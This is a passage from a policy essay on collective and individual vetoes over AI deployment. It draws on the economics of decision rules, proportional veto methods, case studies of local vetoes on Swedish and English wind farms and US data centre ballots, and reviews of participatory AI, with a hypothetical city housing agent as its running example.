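The classic economic argument about how many people should have to agree comes from Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine someone choosing a decision rule before she knows which decisions will come up. The rule exposes her to two costs. One is external costs, the harms that other people's decisions do to her. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* explains that these fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity because she can block anything that would hurt her.

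Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, and they rise with the number of people who must agree. The chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if these are the only costs. People also bear external costs, which are the harms from decisions made without their consent, so a person choosing a rule should pick the one with the lowest total of both. According to *The Rule of Unanimity*, that rule is unanimity only if decision costs are negligible.

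They are negligible for the neighbour's own veto, because the office has to ask only her, but they could be very large for a system that covers a district.

The claim that unanimity reduces external costs to zero also assumes that doing nothing harms nobody. Rae, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible, because people cannot avoid being vulnerable to the authority of others. In the housing case, families who wait longer in hostels because of a refusal never consented to the longer wait.

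### The anticommons and holdouts

In 1998 the property lawyer Michael Heller described shops in Moscow that stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Different bodies held the rights to sell each shop, lease it and decide its use, so a trader needed all of them to agree. Heller called this an anticommons, in which a resource goes to waste because too many people can exclude others from it. A commons has the opposite problem of overuse, because too many people can use the resource.

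The waste depends on people obeying the refusals. Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned that patents could block medical research in the same way, but John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen interviewed people in the field and found few abandoned projects. Researchers bought licences, worked around the patents or quietly ignored them. A gate on the agent's actions would prevent it from ignoring a veto, so binding vetoes could block more than patents did.

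Bargaining should in theory prevent the waste. According to the Coase theorem, which economists derive from a 1960 article by Ronald Coase, people will reach an efficient deal whoever holds the right at the start, if bargaining costs nothing. If the office gains more from the agent than the residents lose, it can pay them to agree. But bargaining can fail if residents hold out for more money, or if nobody knows what the others would really lose.

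Until recently, the Indian state of Gujarat required every resident's consent before a developer could replace an apartment complex, according to *Buying from a Group* (2024). Developers usually compensate residents with flats in the new building, matched to the size of their old ones. This rule gives the last resident to sign a strong bargaining position, because the developer's deals with everyone else are worthless without her consent.

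In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) model several players dividing a sum of money that loses value with each round of delay. At the start of a round, each player can publicly commit to rejecting any offer below a chosen amount, and the commitment holds with a fixed probability. One player, drawn at random, then proposes a division and the others vote. Under unanimity, which gives each player a veto, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay gets worse as the group grows. If the rule requires all but one to agree, every equilibrium is efficient, because anyone who demands too much risks being left out and the players compete to be included.

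This suggests that a city could prevent most holdouts by ignoring a single refusal. But the model covers only how money is divided, not harm to people who voted no. A proposer who can skip one person will skip whoever is most expensive to satisfy, which in the housing case could be the resident with the most to lose.

Unanimity can also encourage cooperation. Fischer and Nicklisch (2006) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants chose how much to give to a shared project, saw what everyone had given, and voted on whether to go ahead. If the project was rejected, they got their money back, minus a fee. Participants gave most when the vote had to be unanimous, perhaps because any one of them could punish a group that gave too little. But unanimity also led to too many rejections.

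### When nobody knows what the others would lose

Bargaining can fail even if nobody makes threats. Suppose the agent would save the office £100,000 a year, and each of 100 residents is equally likely to lose nothing or £1,500, but only the resident knows which. Total losses average £75,000, and the chance that they exceed the saving is less than one in 1,000. The agent is almost certainly worthwhile, and the office could afford to compensate everyone who loses.

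But the office needs all 100 residents to agree and cannot tell which of them would lose. If it pays £1,500 to anyone who claims a loss, everyone has a reason to claim, and the bill comes to £150,000. If it offers everyone £1,000, the most it can afford, the residents who would lose £1,500 refuse.

The office could try to discourage false claims by making the project less likely to go ahead as claims rise. This can help in a small group, where a claimant who lies might lose the whole deal. In a large group, one claim hardly changes the outcome, so a claimant risks almost nothing by lying. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, and Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that under any bargaining scheme, the probability that the project goes ahead falls to zero as the number of people grows. Mailath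 and Postlewaite give an example where this happens even though everyone knows that the project is worthwhile.

The result holds only if everyone must agree, each person's loss is private and independent of the others', and the payments come out of the project's own gains. Those gains must be too small to pay everyone the highest plausible loss. If the agent saved £150,000, or an outside funder added £50,000, the office could pay every resident £1,500.

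Losses from AI systems are probably not independent, because a model that treats large families unfairly harms many people at once. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, showed that a large group with correlated losses can reach the efficient decision, but the payments required are strange. In the housing example, suppose that any number of losers from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that the agent runs regardless of what people report. Anyone who reports a loss gets about £76,000 if all 100 residents report one, and nothing otherwise. A resident who loses £1,500 should expect a 2% chance of this payment, because her own loss suggests that others lose too, so the payment covers her loss on average. A resident who loses nothing should expect a chance of about one in 5,000, so a false claim would earn her about £15 on average.

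The budget balances on average, but about 1% of the time the office would owe £7.6 million for a system that saves £100,000, and the rest of the time residents who lost £1,500 would get nothing. No city would adopt this scheme. Pesendorfer also found that if the budget has to balance every time, large groups still have some chance of agreeing.

The theorems assume that one refusal ends the project. Grüner and Koriyama (2012), in *Public goods, participation constraints, and democracy*, assume instead that a refusal leads to a majority vote with the costs shared equally, and find that efficient schemes may then exist. A resident who expects to lose the vote has less to gain from refusing, but she also has much less protection.

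Separable vetoes largely avoid the problem. Segal and Whinston (2013) explain in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* that for a shared good, such as a public project, the inefficiency gets worse as the group grows. In a market for private goods, the inefficiency shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, because no single trader matters much. If the office paid for references, a neighbour who asked for too much would lose the sale to another.

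### Sen's liberal paradox

When people care about each other's choices, separable vetoes can still conflict with what they want. The economist Amartya Sen showed this in 1970 with an example about who should read a scandalous novel. The housing agent can produce the same conflict.

Suppose the agent needs one reference for the family and could message Ann, Ben or nobody. Ann would prefer that it message nobody, but she would rather it message her than Ben, because she thinks Ben gossips. Ben would prefer that Ann write the reference, because she knows the family better, but he would rather write it himself than see them go without.

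| Comparison | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Message Ann or nobody | Ann, since it concerns only her | Nobody |
| Message Ben or nobody | Ben, since it concerns only him | Ben |
| Message Ann or Ben | Both prefer Ann | Ann |

Nobody beats Ann, Ben beats nobody, and Ann beats Ben. Whatever the agent does, there is another option that it should have chosen.

Sen's proof assumes that people may have any preferences, that at least two people each decide one matter of their own, and that an option everyone prefers must win. Dropping any one of these assumptions removes the contradiction. If Ann and Ben cared only about messages to themselves, they would not disagree. The city could decide that a person's veto outranks a preference everyone shares, in which case the agent messages Ben. Or Ann could waive her veto on the understanding that the agent does not message Ben.

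A veto is also weaker than the right Sen had in mind, because Ben can refuse a message but cannot demand one. The office could therefore respect both vetoes by messaging nobody. The paradox is a reason to let people waive their vetoes, but little reason to deny them vetoes.

### Making collective refusals less fragile

Narrowing the scope of each veto helps most, because it can turn a collective veto into separate ones. A resident who objects to the agent reading her forum posts needs a veto only over her posts, and the agent can run without them. But some effects, such as a change in who gets flats in the district, fall on everyone and cannot be split this way.

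For those, the city can change how many refusals are needed for a block, who holds the veto, or which refusals stand. The table uses the earlier example of 500 people who each refuse with probability 1%.

| Rule | Chance that the system survives |
|---|---|
| Any one refusal stops it | 0.7% |
| A court sets aside nine in ten refusals as groundless | 61% |
| Five neighbourhood panels hold the veto, each refusing with probability 1% | 95% |
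| It takes ten refusals to stop it | 97% |

A court can throw out a refusal that rests on a factual mistake or an open demand for money, but it is much worse at spotting a resident who exaggerates her loss. Requiring ten refusals to block a system avoids the need for a judge, but it leaves nine people without a remedy however badly the system harms them.

A liability rule can replace the veto, letting the office proceed if it pays compensation. Segal and Whinston studied a polluting firm with many victims and found that the total payment should equal the total expected harm. If everyone can bargain afterwards, paying the entire sum to one victim minimises the subsidy needed for an efficient deal. The other victims would then get nothing, which is a good reason for a city not to design vetoes for efficiency alone.

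Expiry dates help if they apply to refusals. If 100 holders decide afresh each year, the system can run in about 37% of years, whereas a single permanent refusal would end it for good. Expiry dates do harm if they apply to permissions while refusals remain permanent. A system that needed new consent from all 100 holders every year would then have only a 0.7% chance of surviving five years, the same as if 500 holders each decided once.

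### Vetoes in proportion to group size

A threshold treats a refusal as all or nothing. Another approach lets each group rule out a share of the possible ways to run the system, in proportion to the group's size. The economist Hervé Moulin worked this out in 1981, and *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) sets out the details.

Suppose n people rank m policies. A group of k people can strike this many:

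v = ⌈mk/n⌉ − 1

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 100 people and 10 policies, a group of 30 can strike 10 × 30/100 − 1 = 2 policies. Subtracting 1 prevents the whole group of 100 from striking all ten.

A group can block a policy if all its members prefer the same set of other policies to it, and the group has enough strikes to remove everything outside that set. The proportional veto core consists of the policies that no group can block. Moulin proved that at least one such policy always exists.

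Suppose a panel of 70 residents and 30 people from hostels considers ten ways for the agent to rank applicants, from A to J.

| Group | Order of preference | Strikes | Policies it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 residents | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J | 6 | E, F, G, H, I, J |
| 30 people from hostels | I, H, G, F, E, D, C, B, A, J | 2 | A, J |

In an ordinary vote, A would win by 70 to 30. Under the proportional veto, the people from the hostels block A because they all prefer eight other policies to it. The core contains B, C and D, the residents' second, third and fourth choices.

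The groups do not need to register in advance, because the rule checks every possible combination of people. Checking them one by one would take far too long, but Ianovski and Kondratev found a fast method. They also found that when many people rank a few policies at random, the core contains half the policies on average, so the panel needs a further rule to choose one. Under their proposal, each policy starts full and everyone "eats" the one they like least at the same speed, moving to their least favorite of those left when it is gone, and the policy that lasts longest wins.

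The result depends heavily on who writes the list. If the office replaced three of the ten policies with near-copies of A, the 30 could strike only two of the copies and might get the third.

People sometimes have to live with a set of rules rather than a single policy. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, give the example of a university department that adopts ten binding guidelines for supervising doctoral students. They extend Moulin's idea so that no group has to accept a disproportionate number of rules it dislikes. A suitable set always exists, and there are practical ways to find one. Checking whether someone else's set qualifies is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. But there is a fast check for any particular group, so a tenants' association could find out whether the office had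 treated its members fairly.

### Policies learned by a machine

A panel can rank ten policies, but reinforcement learning selects from an unlimited number. The usual approach is to express each person's preferences as numerical scores and train a model to maximise the total. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that the result depends on the scale of each person's scores. Doubling all of one person's scores can change the chosen policy, even though her preferences haven't changed.

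The method uses the order of each person's preferences instead. It describes a policy by how often the system takes each action in each situation, so every policy is a point in a geometric shape. There are too many policies to count, so the method measures sets of them by volume. A group with 30% of the people can block a policy if all its members prefer every policy in a region that fills slightly more than 70% of the shape.

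To find a policy that nobody can block, the algorithm goes through the people one at a time, removing the remaining policies that each person likes least. With 100 people, it removes about 1% of the original volume for each person. It then picks the policy with the highest total score from those left.

Alamdari and colleagues did not test this veto rule in their experiments, but they tested related ones. In one simulation, a system chose which of five warehouses to inspect, and each of five people cared about a different one. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well. Maximising the total score gave a Gini index of 0.44 and almost ignored one person. Choosing the policy that ranked as high as possible in everyone's own ranking gave 0.02.

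Volume is a questionable measure of importance. Most possible policies for a housing agent are absurd, such as offering every flat to the same applicant. If absurd policies fill 30% of the shape, a group of 30 people might use up its whole veto on policies that nobody would adopt.

### Statements that nobody can block

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) applies the proportional veto to text. It builds on the Habermas machine, a 2024 system in which a language model drafts statements that a divided group might accept and a voting rule is used to choose between them. That rule favours majorities, so it can choose a statement that a large minority hates.

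In this method, a language model writes many statements. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a person at random and removes the remaining statement that person likes least, until one is left. With high probability, no group can block the result by more than a small margin. The number of statements needed depends on the margin and not on the size of the population, so the method could work for a whole city.

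However, for a margin of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 10,800 statements, too many for anyone to pick a least favourite. Far fewer were enough in their experiments, which used 100 simulated people and 100 statements on each of six political topics. The algorithm had access to only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. On abortion, a rule that selects from the veto core missed the standard by an average of 0.0008, compared with 0.011 for the Habermas machine's voting rule and 0.087 for choosing the statement with the most first preferences.

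The language model did worse when it wrote a compromise itself for an unusual population. With only conservative voters, its statements on abortion missed by 0.11 to 0.28, depending on how much information it had about them, while the core-based rule missed by 0.0013. A language model simulated all the voters, so the experiment does not show how real people would respond.

The model that writes the statements also affects how much power each group has. Suppose the city wants a statement of principles for the housing agent, and only 5% of the drafts let applicants refuse the ranking. People who prefer those drafts to the rest could block all the rest only if they made up more than 95% of the population. An office that chose the model, or wrote its prompt, could therefore weaken a group's veto without changing the voting rule. Chooi and colleagues say the mix of statements has to be broadly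 acceptable to the voters, and suggest generating each statement from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen person.

### What one person can still stop

None of these methods gives a single person the right to stop the system. With 100 people and ten policies, it takes 11 people to strike one policy. One person can strike a policy alone only if there are more than 100 policies, and the agent could still run under any of the others.

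The methods also always select one of the listed options. If the list contains only ways of running the agent, the panel cannot refuse the agent. Even if "no agent" is on the list, any 11 people who rank it last can veto that option, so a proportional veto can protect an agent from refusal.

The city should therefore make three decisions separately. The panel first votes on whether the office may use an agent, with the threshold set so that no single member can block it. If the panel agrees, the city removes any policy that would let the agent message someone who has refused or use a file that a former tenant has withheld. Groups on the panel then strike the policies they like least from those that remain. The neighbour's refusal holds under every remaining policy, so no majority can override it.

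## What local vetoes have blocked

Communities already hold collective vetoes over wind farms and data centres, and they use them often. A panel with a veto over the housing agent might refuse far more than 1% of the time.

| Case | What a proposal needed | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, wind power, 2021–2025 | The municipality's approval | 157 projects | Municipalities stopped 119 (76%) |
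| England, wind power, 2016–2022 | A site in a local plan and the community's backing | 14 applications, down from 282 in 2009–2014 | Authorities approved 12 |
| United States, data centres, 3 November 2026 | Varied by town | 41 ballot measures | Voters went against the industry in 40 |

### Sweden's municipal veto

Since 2009, a wind farm in Sweden has needed the approval of the municipality where it would stand, unless the national government has itself permitted the project. The law doesn't specify grounds for refusal. A municipality can change its mind until the permit is final, even during an appeal.

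Westander and Kaufmann (2026), in *Kommunala vetot landbaserad vindkraft*, counted the decisions on land for Green Power Sweden, an industry body.

| Year | Projects stopped at any stage | Formal applications refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| 2022 | 15 of 21 (71%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| 2023 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| 2024 | 17 of 27 (63%) | 12 of 22 (55%) |
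| 2025 | 43 of 46 (93%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |

The middle column probably overstates the refusal rate, because it counts projects that have not yet applied for a permit only if the municipality has stopped them. The right-hand column leaves out projects that developers dropped after a council majority opposed them. Over the five years, municipalities refused 60% of formal applications, so the true rate is probably between 60% and 76%.

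Some vetoed projects would have failed anyway. In an earlier count for the industry, Westander Klimat och Energi (2024) found that vetoes had stopped at least 2,382 turbines and estimated that 1,322 of them would otherwise have received final permits. Those would have produced about 26 terawatt-hours a year, nearly a fifth of Sweden's electricity use.

The refusal rate rose from 53% to 93% in two years, although the veto did not change. *Beyond the backyard* (Haikola, Anshelm and Niskanen, 2024) describes how wind power became a national political dispute. Before 2010 every party in parliament saw it as the key technology for the energy transition, but the 2022 election brought in a government that had promised an end to "steel forests of wind turbines".

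In 2021 a government inquiry proposed keeping the veto but requiring municipalities to decide early and not reverse their decisions. As of February 2026, municipalities could still reverse them.

### The English wind farms that nobody proposed

A planning rule nearly ended onshore wind development in England with hardly any refusals. From June 2015, a new wind farm had to be in an area marked as suitable for wind in a local or neighbourhood plan. The developer also had to show that it had addressed the local community's concerns and won the community's backing.

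Windemer (2023) compared planning records from before and after the change. Developers applied to build on 282 sites between 2009 and 2014, or 47 a year. Between 2016 and 2022 they made 14 applications, or two a year, a fall of about 96%. Authorities approved 12 wind farms in the later period, so the approval rate appears to have risen from 56% to about 86%. Counting only refusals would therefore miss the fall in applications and wrongly suggest that English councils had become more favourable to wind power.

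At the earlier rate, developers would have applied for about 330 sites in those seven years, which is more than 300 above the actual number. The planning consultancy Turley (2025) estimates that developers withdrew or councils rejected only 54 applications because of the policy. The policy therefore mostly stopped projects before developers applied.

In most places, the main obstacle was the lack of an area marked for wind, rather than residents' objections. Windemer found that 90% of planning authorities had marked none, so they could not approve a new wind farm even if every neighbour wanted one. Some had never considered the question closely, and one council said it knew of no significant demand for wind farms. Another marked suitable areas in a draft plan, but the national heritage and nature agencies objected that nowhere in its area was suitable.

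The loss of subsidies, which the government withdrew in 2015 and restored in 2021, also contributed. Across the UK, the capacity of new applications fell between 2014 and 2017, but Current News' *UK wind sector poised for massive uptick in onshore planning applications* reports that it then recovered, to over 1.5 gigawatts in 2018 and over three gigawatts in 2023. Applications in England did not recover. In 2023, developers made none there for new wind farms supplying the public grid, according to Thrive Renewables' *Proof is in the pudding?* (2024). Scotland is windier and less densely populated, which explains some of the gap between the two countries, but the planning rule probably explains most of England's failure to recover.

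A new government dropped both tests on 8 July 2024. In 2025 developers applied to build 233 megawatts in England, compared with 188 megawatts in the previous nine years combined, according to The Energyst (2026). That is less than the 271 megawatts a year that authorities approved between 2009 and 2014, and under 5% of the UK total for 2025. Wind farms take years to plan, and Bird & Bird's *UK Government Lifts Ban on Onshore Wind* (2024) warned that grid connection delays would remain. Since 31 December 2025, the national government has again decided on the largest new projects.

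### The American votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres. They approved 27 that restricted or opposed the industry and rejected 13 that favoured it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, which voted down an extra review for large developments. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down the other 40 results.

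| Effect of the vote | Measures |
|---|---|
| Bans all data centres | 5 |
| Bans most data centres, or only large ones | 12 |
| Pauses construction for six months | 3 |
| Refuses a rezoning, a new land use or a set of negotiating terms | 6 |
| Adds zoning rules, a public vote or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Advisory only | 9 |

Of the 40 local measures, 31 were binding, and 20 of those forbid at least some construction. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, overstates the result by saying that voters everywhere but Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. In Bloomington, Illinois, 77.5% of voters supported a moratorium on the largest data centres, but the vote was advisory. Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, notes that the city council had already passed a six-month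 pause in May and that the city had then released draft regulations for developers.

Few of the votes clearly stopped a particular project. News reports and ballot summaries identify six that binding votes affected.

| Place | Project | Position after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Ohio | A $6 billion data centre | Voters refused to rezone the land |
| Trenton, Ohio | An Amazon project on 600 acres | The city cannot go ahead with annexing the land |
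| Trenton, Ohio | A 250-megawatt centre by the developer Prologis | Construction had begun, and Prologis is suing |
| Sunbury, Ohio | An Amazon centre | The city is studying whether the ban applies |
| Ashville, Ohio | A centre by the company EdgeConneX | Voters rejected the terms meant to guide negotiations |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | A centre on a former General Motors site | It needs another public vote if it costs over $450 million |

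The votes blocked the first two, at least for now, and put the next two in doubt. Other bans may have stopped projects that attracted less attention or deterred developers who had not yet announced anything.

The American figure of 40 out of 41 is not comparable with Sweden's refusal rate, because every Swedish wind farm needs the municipality's approval, whereas more than half of the American measures began as citizens' initiatives, in places where opponents had already organised. But opposition is also common elsewhere. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites a poll in which only 11% of Americans said they would support an AI data centre in their community.

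### Attempts to get round the votes

Developers have mainly gone to court. Trenton changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres, and that December it gave Prologis a certificate authorising the use of its site. A resident appealed against the site plan in April 2026 and lost in June. In November about 80% of voters approved a ban on data centres that need more than 25 megawatts. Prologis sued nine days later, arguing that the ban is unconstitutional and cannot apply to a project on which it has already spent more than $42 million (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). Lawyers for residents want the city to revoke the certificate.

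Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted stricter zoning in October. The developers had already applied under the old rules, so they did not need to sue, and the planning commission approved their centre by five votes to none in November.

Other disputes concern whether residents may vote at all. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of a data centre zone collected 21,029 valid signatures for a referendum, which required 15,611. A judge then ruled that the county's charter did not allow one on that kind of ordinance, according to Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*. In September the Ohio Supreme Court blocked a measure to restrict data centres in Wilmington.

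Developers do not always win. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a challenge to a local moratorium, although the developer may file again.

State governments could override local bans, but several have instead restricted data centres themselves or strengthened local control. New York has paused the largest data centres statewide, and Pennsylvania now requires local consent before issuing state permits, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it, citing its effect on a $550 million redevelopment in one town. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that states have overruled local limits on housing but are unlikely to do the same for data centres because they are so unpopular.

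### Whether payment changes the answer

The closest thing to a test comes from Sweden, where the government announced in September 2024 that municipalities would receive a sum equal to the property tax on their wind farms. Westander and Kaufmann report that approvals rose from 29% of projects before the announcement to 50% in the rest of the year. There were 27 projects in 2024, so the counts were probably 5 of 17 before and 5 of 10 after. A rise at least that large would happen by chance about one time in four.

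The government then paid nothing in 2025, and municipalities stopped 93% of projects. The municipalities' association and two wind power groups blamed the delayed payment, according to Energymagz (2025). All three had an interest in getting the money paid, and hostility to wind power may have been growing anyway. The figures suggest that promising payment might help a little, but that councils will not keep approving projects if the money doesn't arrive.

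People also disagree about who should get the money. Axelsson, Matti and Pakkala (2026) analysed Swedish surveys from 2022 to 2025. Support for giving the property tax to municipalities was higher where the municipality had either approved or refused a wind farm. In municipalities that had approved some projects and refused others, residents were more supportive of sharing revenue with people who live near the turbines, and more opposed to abolishing the veto. These are views about policy, so they do not show that anyone would accept a wind farm in return for the money.

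The village of DeForest, Wisconsin, turned down a $12 billion data centre even though its developer had offered more wide-ranging investments and protections than any developer before it, according to *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026).

Ownership may work better than payment, but the evidence is mostly about attitudes. Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen (2010) compared the Scottish island of Gigha, where residents own the turbines, with nearby Kintyre, where companies own them. The islanders were more positive about wind power, though people in both places mostly accepted it. Gigha's residents had chosen to buy their turbines, so they may already have favored wind power.

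Asking for consent earlier makes a refusal cheaper, but there is little sign that it makes consent more likely. Swedish municipalities blocked 43 projects in 2025, 25 of them before the developer had applied for a permit, which saved the developer some of the cost of an application. If Trenton had held its vote before it issued the certificate, Prologis would have had a much weaker claim to compensation or an exemption.

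### Who pays for a refusal

One reading of these cases is that local vetoes let a few places make everyone else worse off. In 2025, Swedish municipalities refused wind farms that would have produced 12.5 terawatt-hours a year and approved ones that would produce 0.3. Onshore wind power has to grow by 5.4 terawatt-hours a year to match the average of the Swedish Energy Agency's long-term scenarios. Municipalities in the south, parts of which are short of electricity, stopped 80% of projects between 2021 and 2025, compared with 64% in the north. Holder's *'Staggering': England's onshore wind ban costing British billpayers £5.1bn a year* reports an estimate that the English planning rule cost UK households £182 each in a single year. Most of those households had no say in the decisions.

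On the opposite reading, the vetoes reveal harms that earlier decisions ignored. Mahoney describes data centres as the latest case of an old pattern in which Black communities get the pollution while others benefit. Opponents in Trenton complained about noise, water use and air pollution, and said that officials had hidden details of the project. In Joliet, Illinois, developers are in court over $587 million in advance payments meant to keep the project's costs off other customers' electricity bills. Whoever wins, the dispute shows that a data centre can cost people a lot of money without their being consulted.

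A refusal alone is not enough to tell whether residents are being selfish or bear costs that nobody has paid for. If the costs are the reason, paying residents or reducing the harm should change more of their answers. When the Swedish government promised to pay host municipalities more, it conceded that they had been getting too little. It did not pay in 2025, so that year's refusals are poor evidence that municipalities were being selfish. Unpaid costs explain DeForest's refusal less well, although its residents may have valued what they would lose at more than the developer offered.

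The first reading is stronger for wind power than for data centres. Refusing a wind farm reduces the supply of clean electricity for other people, and the remaining sites may be worse. Refusing a data centre may only send it to another town, and may also keep electricity bills from rising outside the town that refused. But if most towns refuse, the cost of computing will rise for everyone, including people who had no vote on the refusals.

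### From buildings to AI systems

How much a veto blocks depends on how easily the project can move. Suppose 76% of towns would refuse a project, and each decides independently. A developer who can build in only one town has a 24% chance of approval, while one who can try ten towns has a 94% chance of finding at least one that agrees. If 93% of towns would refuse, the chance with ten towns is still about 52%. The American votes are too recent to show where the developers will go.

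Data centre vetoes give people almost no control over how an AI system treats them. Even if the city banned data centres, the housing office's agent could still rank applicants and message the neighbour from servers in another state. A national shortage of computing power might make the agent more expensive, but it would do the same to a harmless translation tool.

The district's veto does not have this problem because it covers use of the agent on people in the district, wherever the servers are. A supplier could still avoid the veto by selling only to cities without such panels.

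If suppliers expect a refusal and never bid, the panel will record few refusals, and the city may think it has lost nothing through the veto. The city should therefore record how many suppliers bid before and after it creates the panel, and ask those that stay away why. It should also require the panel to answer by a fixed date, and a court should be able to order a decision if the panel misses it. Otherwise a panel that never meets would block every system, as English councils without a wind map blocked wind projects.

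Trenton's dispute shows the risk of a late refusal. If the panel approved the agent and then refused it a year later, the supplier could argue, like Prologis, that it had spent money relying on the approval. The contract should end on a refusal and cap what the city then owes.

These refusal rates probably do not apply to the housing agent. Wind farms and data centres put most of the nuisance in one place and spread most of the benefit across a country, which gives the hosts a reason to refuse. The housing agent's benefits and harms mostly fall within the same city, and a panel that includes families from the hostels would hear from people on both sides. Its members might agree more often than Swedish municipalities do, but the jump from 53% to 93% in Sweden shows how quickly opinion can change once an issue enters national politics. The same could happen with AI. In an exit poll that Whalen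 cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

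## Telling a working veto from a token one

A city can give third parties a binding veto by law and still never have to obey a refusal. It could ask the district's panel to decide after signing the contract, or announce the neighbours' veto in a notice that few of them read. The law would look the same as one that works, so an outsider has to judge the veto by what happens when people try to use it.

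### Where a veto sits on Arnstein's ladder

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked ways of involving citizens by how much power each gave them. Her examples came from US federal programmes, including Model Cities, which paid for plans to renew poor neighbourhoods.

| Rung | What citizens can do | Arnstein's category |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | Citizen power |
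| 7. Delegated power | Make most of the decisions | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate decisions with officials | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Advise from a few seats on a board | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Give their views | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Hear what officials have planned | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to "cure" them | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to a plan | Non-participation |

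On the token rungs of Arnstein's ladder, people can hear and be heard, but they cannot make officials act on what they say. Arnstein found vetoes higher up, under partnership and delegated power. In Philadelphia, a residents' council could hold back any Model Cities plan until the city had settled its objections. The council received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners, and could draft plans, such as an experimental income scheme for 900 poor families. But federal law let the elected city council reject any plan, so the residents' power to stop the city's plans did not guarantee that their own would go ahead.

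The housing panel can refuse the agent but has no power to propose alternatives. It can't, for example, order the office to hire three more officers. If the only alternative is an office that cannot keep up with its waiting list, members may approve an agent they dislike. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, argues that people who design technology with communities should also explore options without AI. The city could require the office to present an option without AI with every proposal, and to cost any alternative the panel suggests.

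Of the first 75 Model Cities, about 15 shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so only after residents angrily demanded it.

### What reviews of participatory AI found

Researchers have used the ladder to judge "participatory AI" projects, which involve affected people in designing or governing a system. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 research papers and interviewed 12 of their authors. All 80 projects let people help shape the user interface. Eight let them help set the system's scope and purpose (Gautam gives ten, perhaps from misreading 10%), and none let them rule out AI. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80. Of the 68 projects that used surveys, interviews or similar methods to learn what people wanted, 57 did so only once.

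The zero is partly due to how the papers were chosen. Delgado and colleagues looked for papers about designing AI, so they would have missed a community that had refused AI at the start. But their interviewees also reported that people could often discuss how an organisation would deploy AI, but not whether it would.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 projects and classed 39 as led by communities, three as co-governance and only six as public consultation. These figures do not show that participation has deepened since 2023, because the study included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. Participants helped define the problem in 85 projects but helped train the model in only 16. None of these categories shows whether participants could have stopped the system.

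Proposals are ahead of practice. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue for a "right to AI" and adapt Arnstein's ladder into four tiers. In the lowest, people use AI services but have no real say in how the services work. In the next two, companies or governments make the decisions and may take some public input. In the top tier, citizens might jointly own training data and hold assemblies that oversee deployment, although specialists would still guide technical choices in fields such as medicine. Mushkani's later thesis, *The urban right to AI*, applies the idea to city purchasing through contract clauses that require a city to reapprove a system after certain changes. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls for paid community bodies with authority over the thresholds a high-risk system must meet before deployment.

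*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) comes closest to studying vetoes. It examines 22 documents about public-sector technology in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland, and argues that agencies record the kinds of input that fit their forms and lose the kinds that would restrict them most. For example, Allegheny County uses a tool that scores families when someone reports possible child maltreatment. The county's records cover questions about data, but not the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger.

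Oakland did best of the three American cases, which Pandey and Saxena credit to four features: a binding veto that existed in law before any particular dispute, an oversight body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the city, and a yearly review. However, the elected council holds the veto, and the oversight body only advises it. These three cases also cannot show that the same features would be enough outside the United States.

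### Participation-washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look fairer or more democratic than it is. They pointed to city planning, where some permits now require workshops and experts may hold them without taking account of what anyone says. The charge is hard to prove against a particular project. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues note that the field has no agreed minimum standard for participation.

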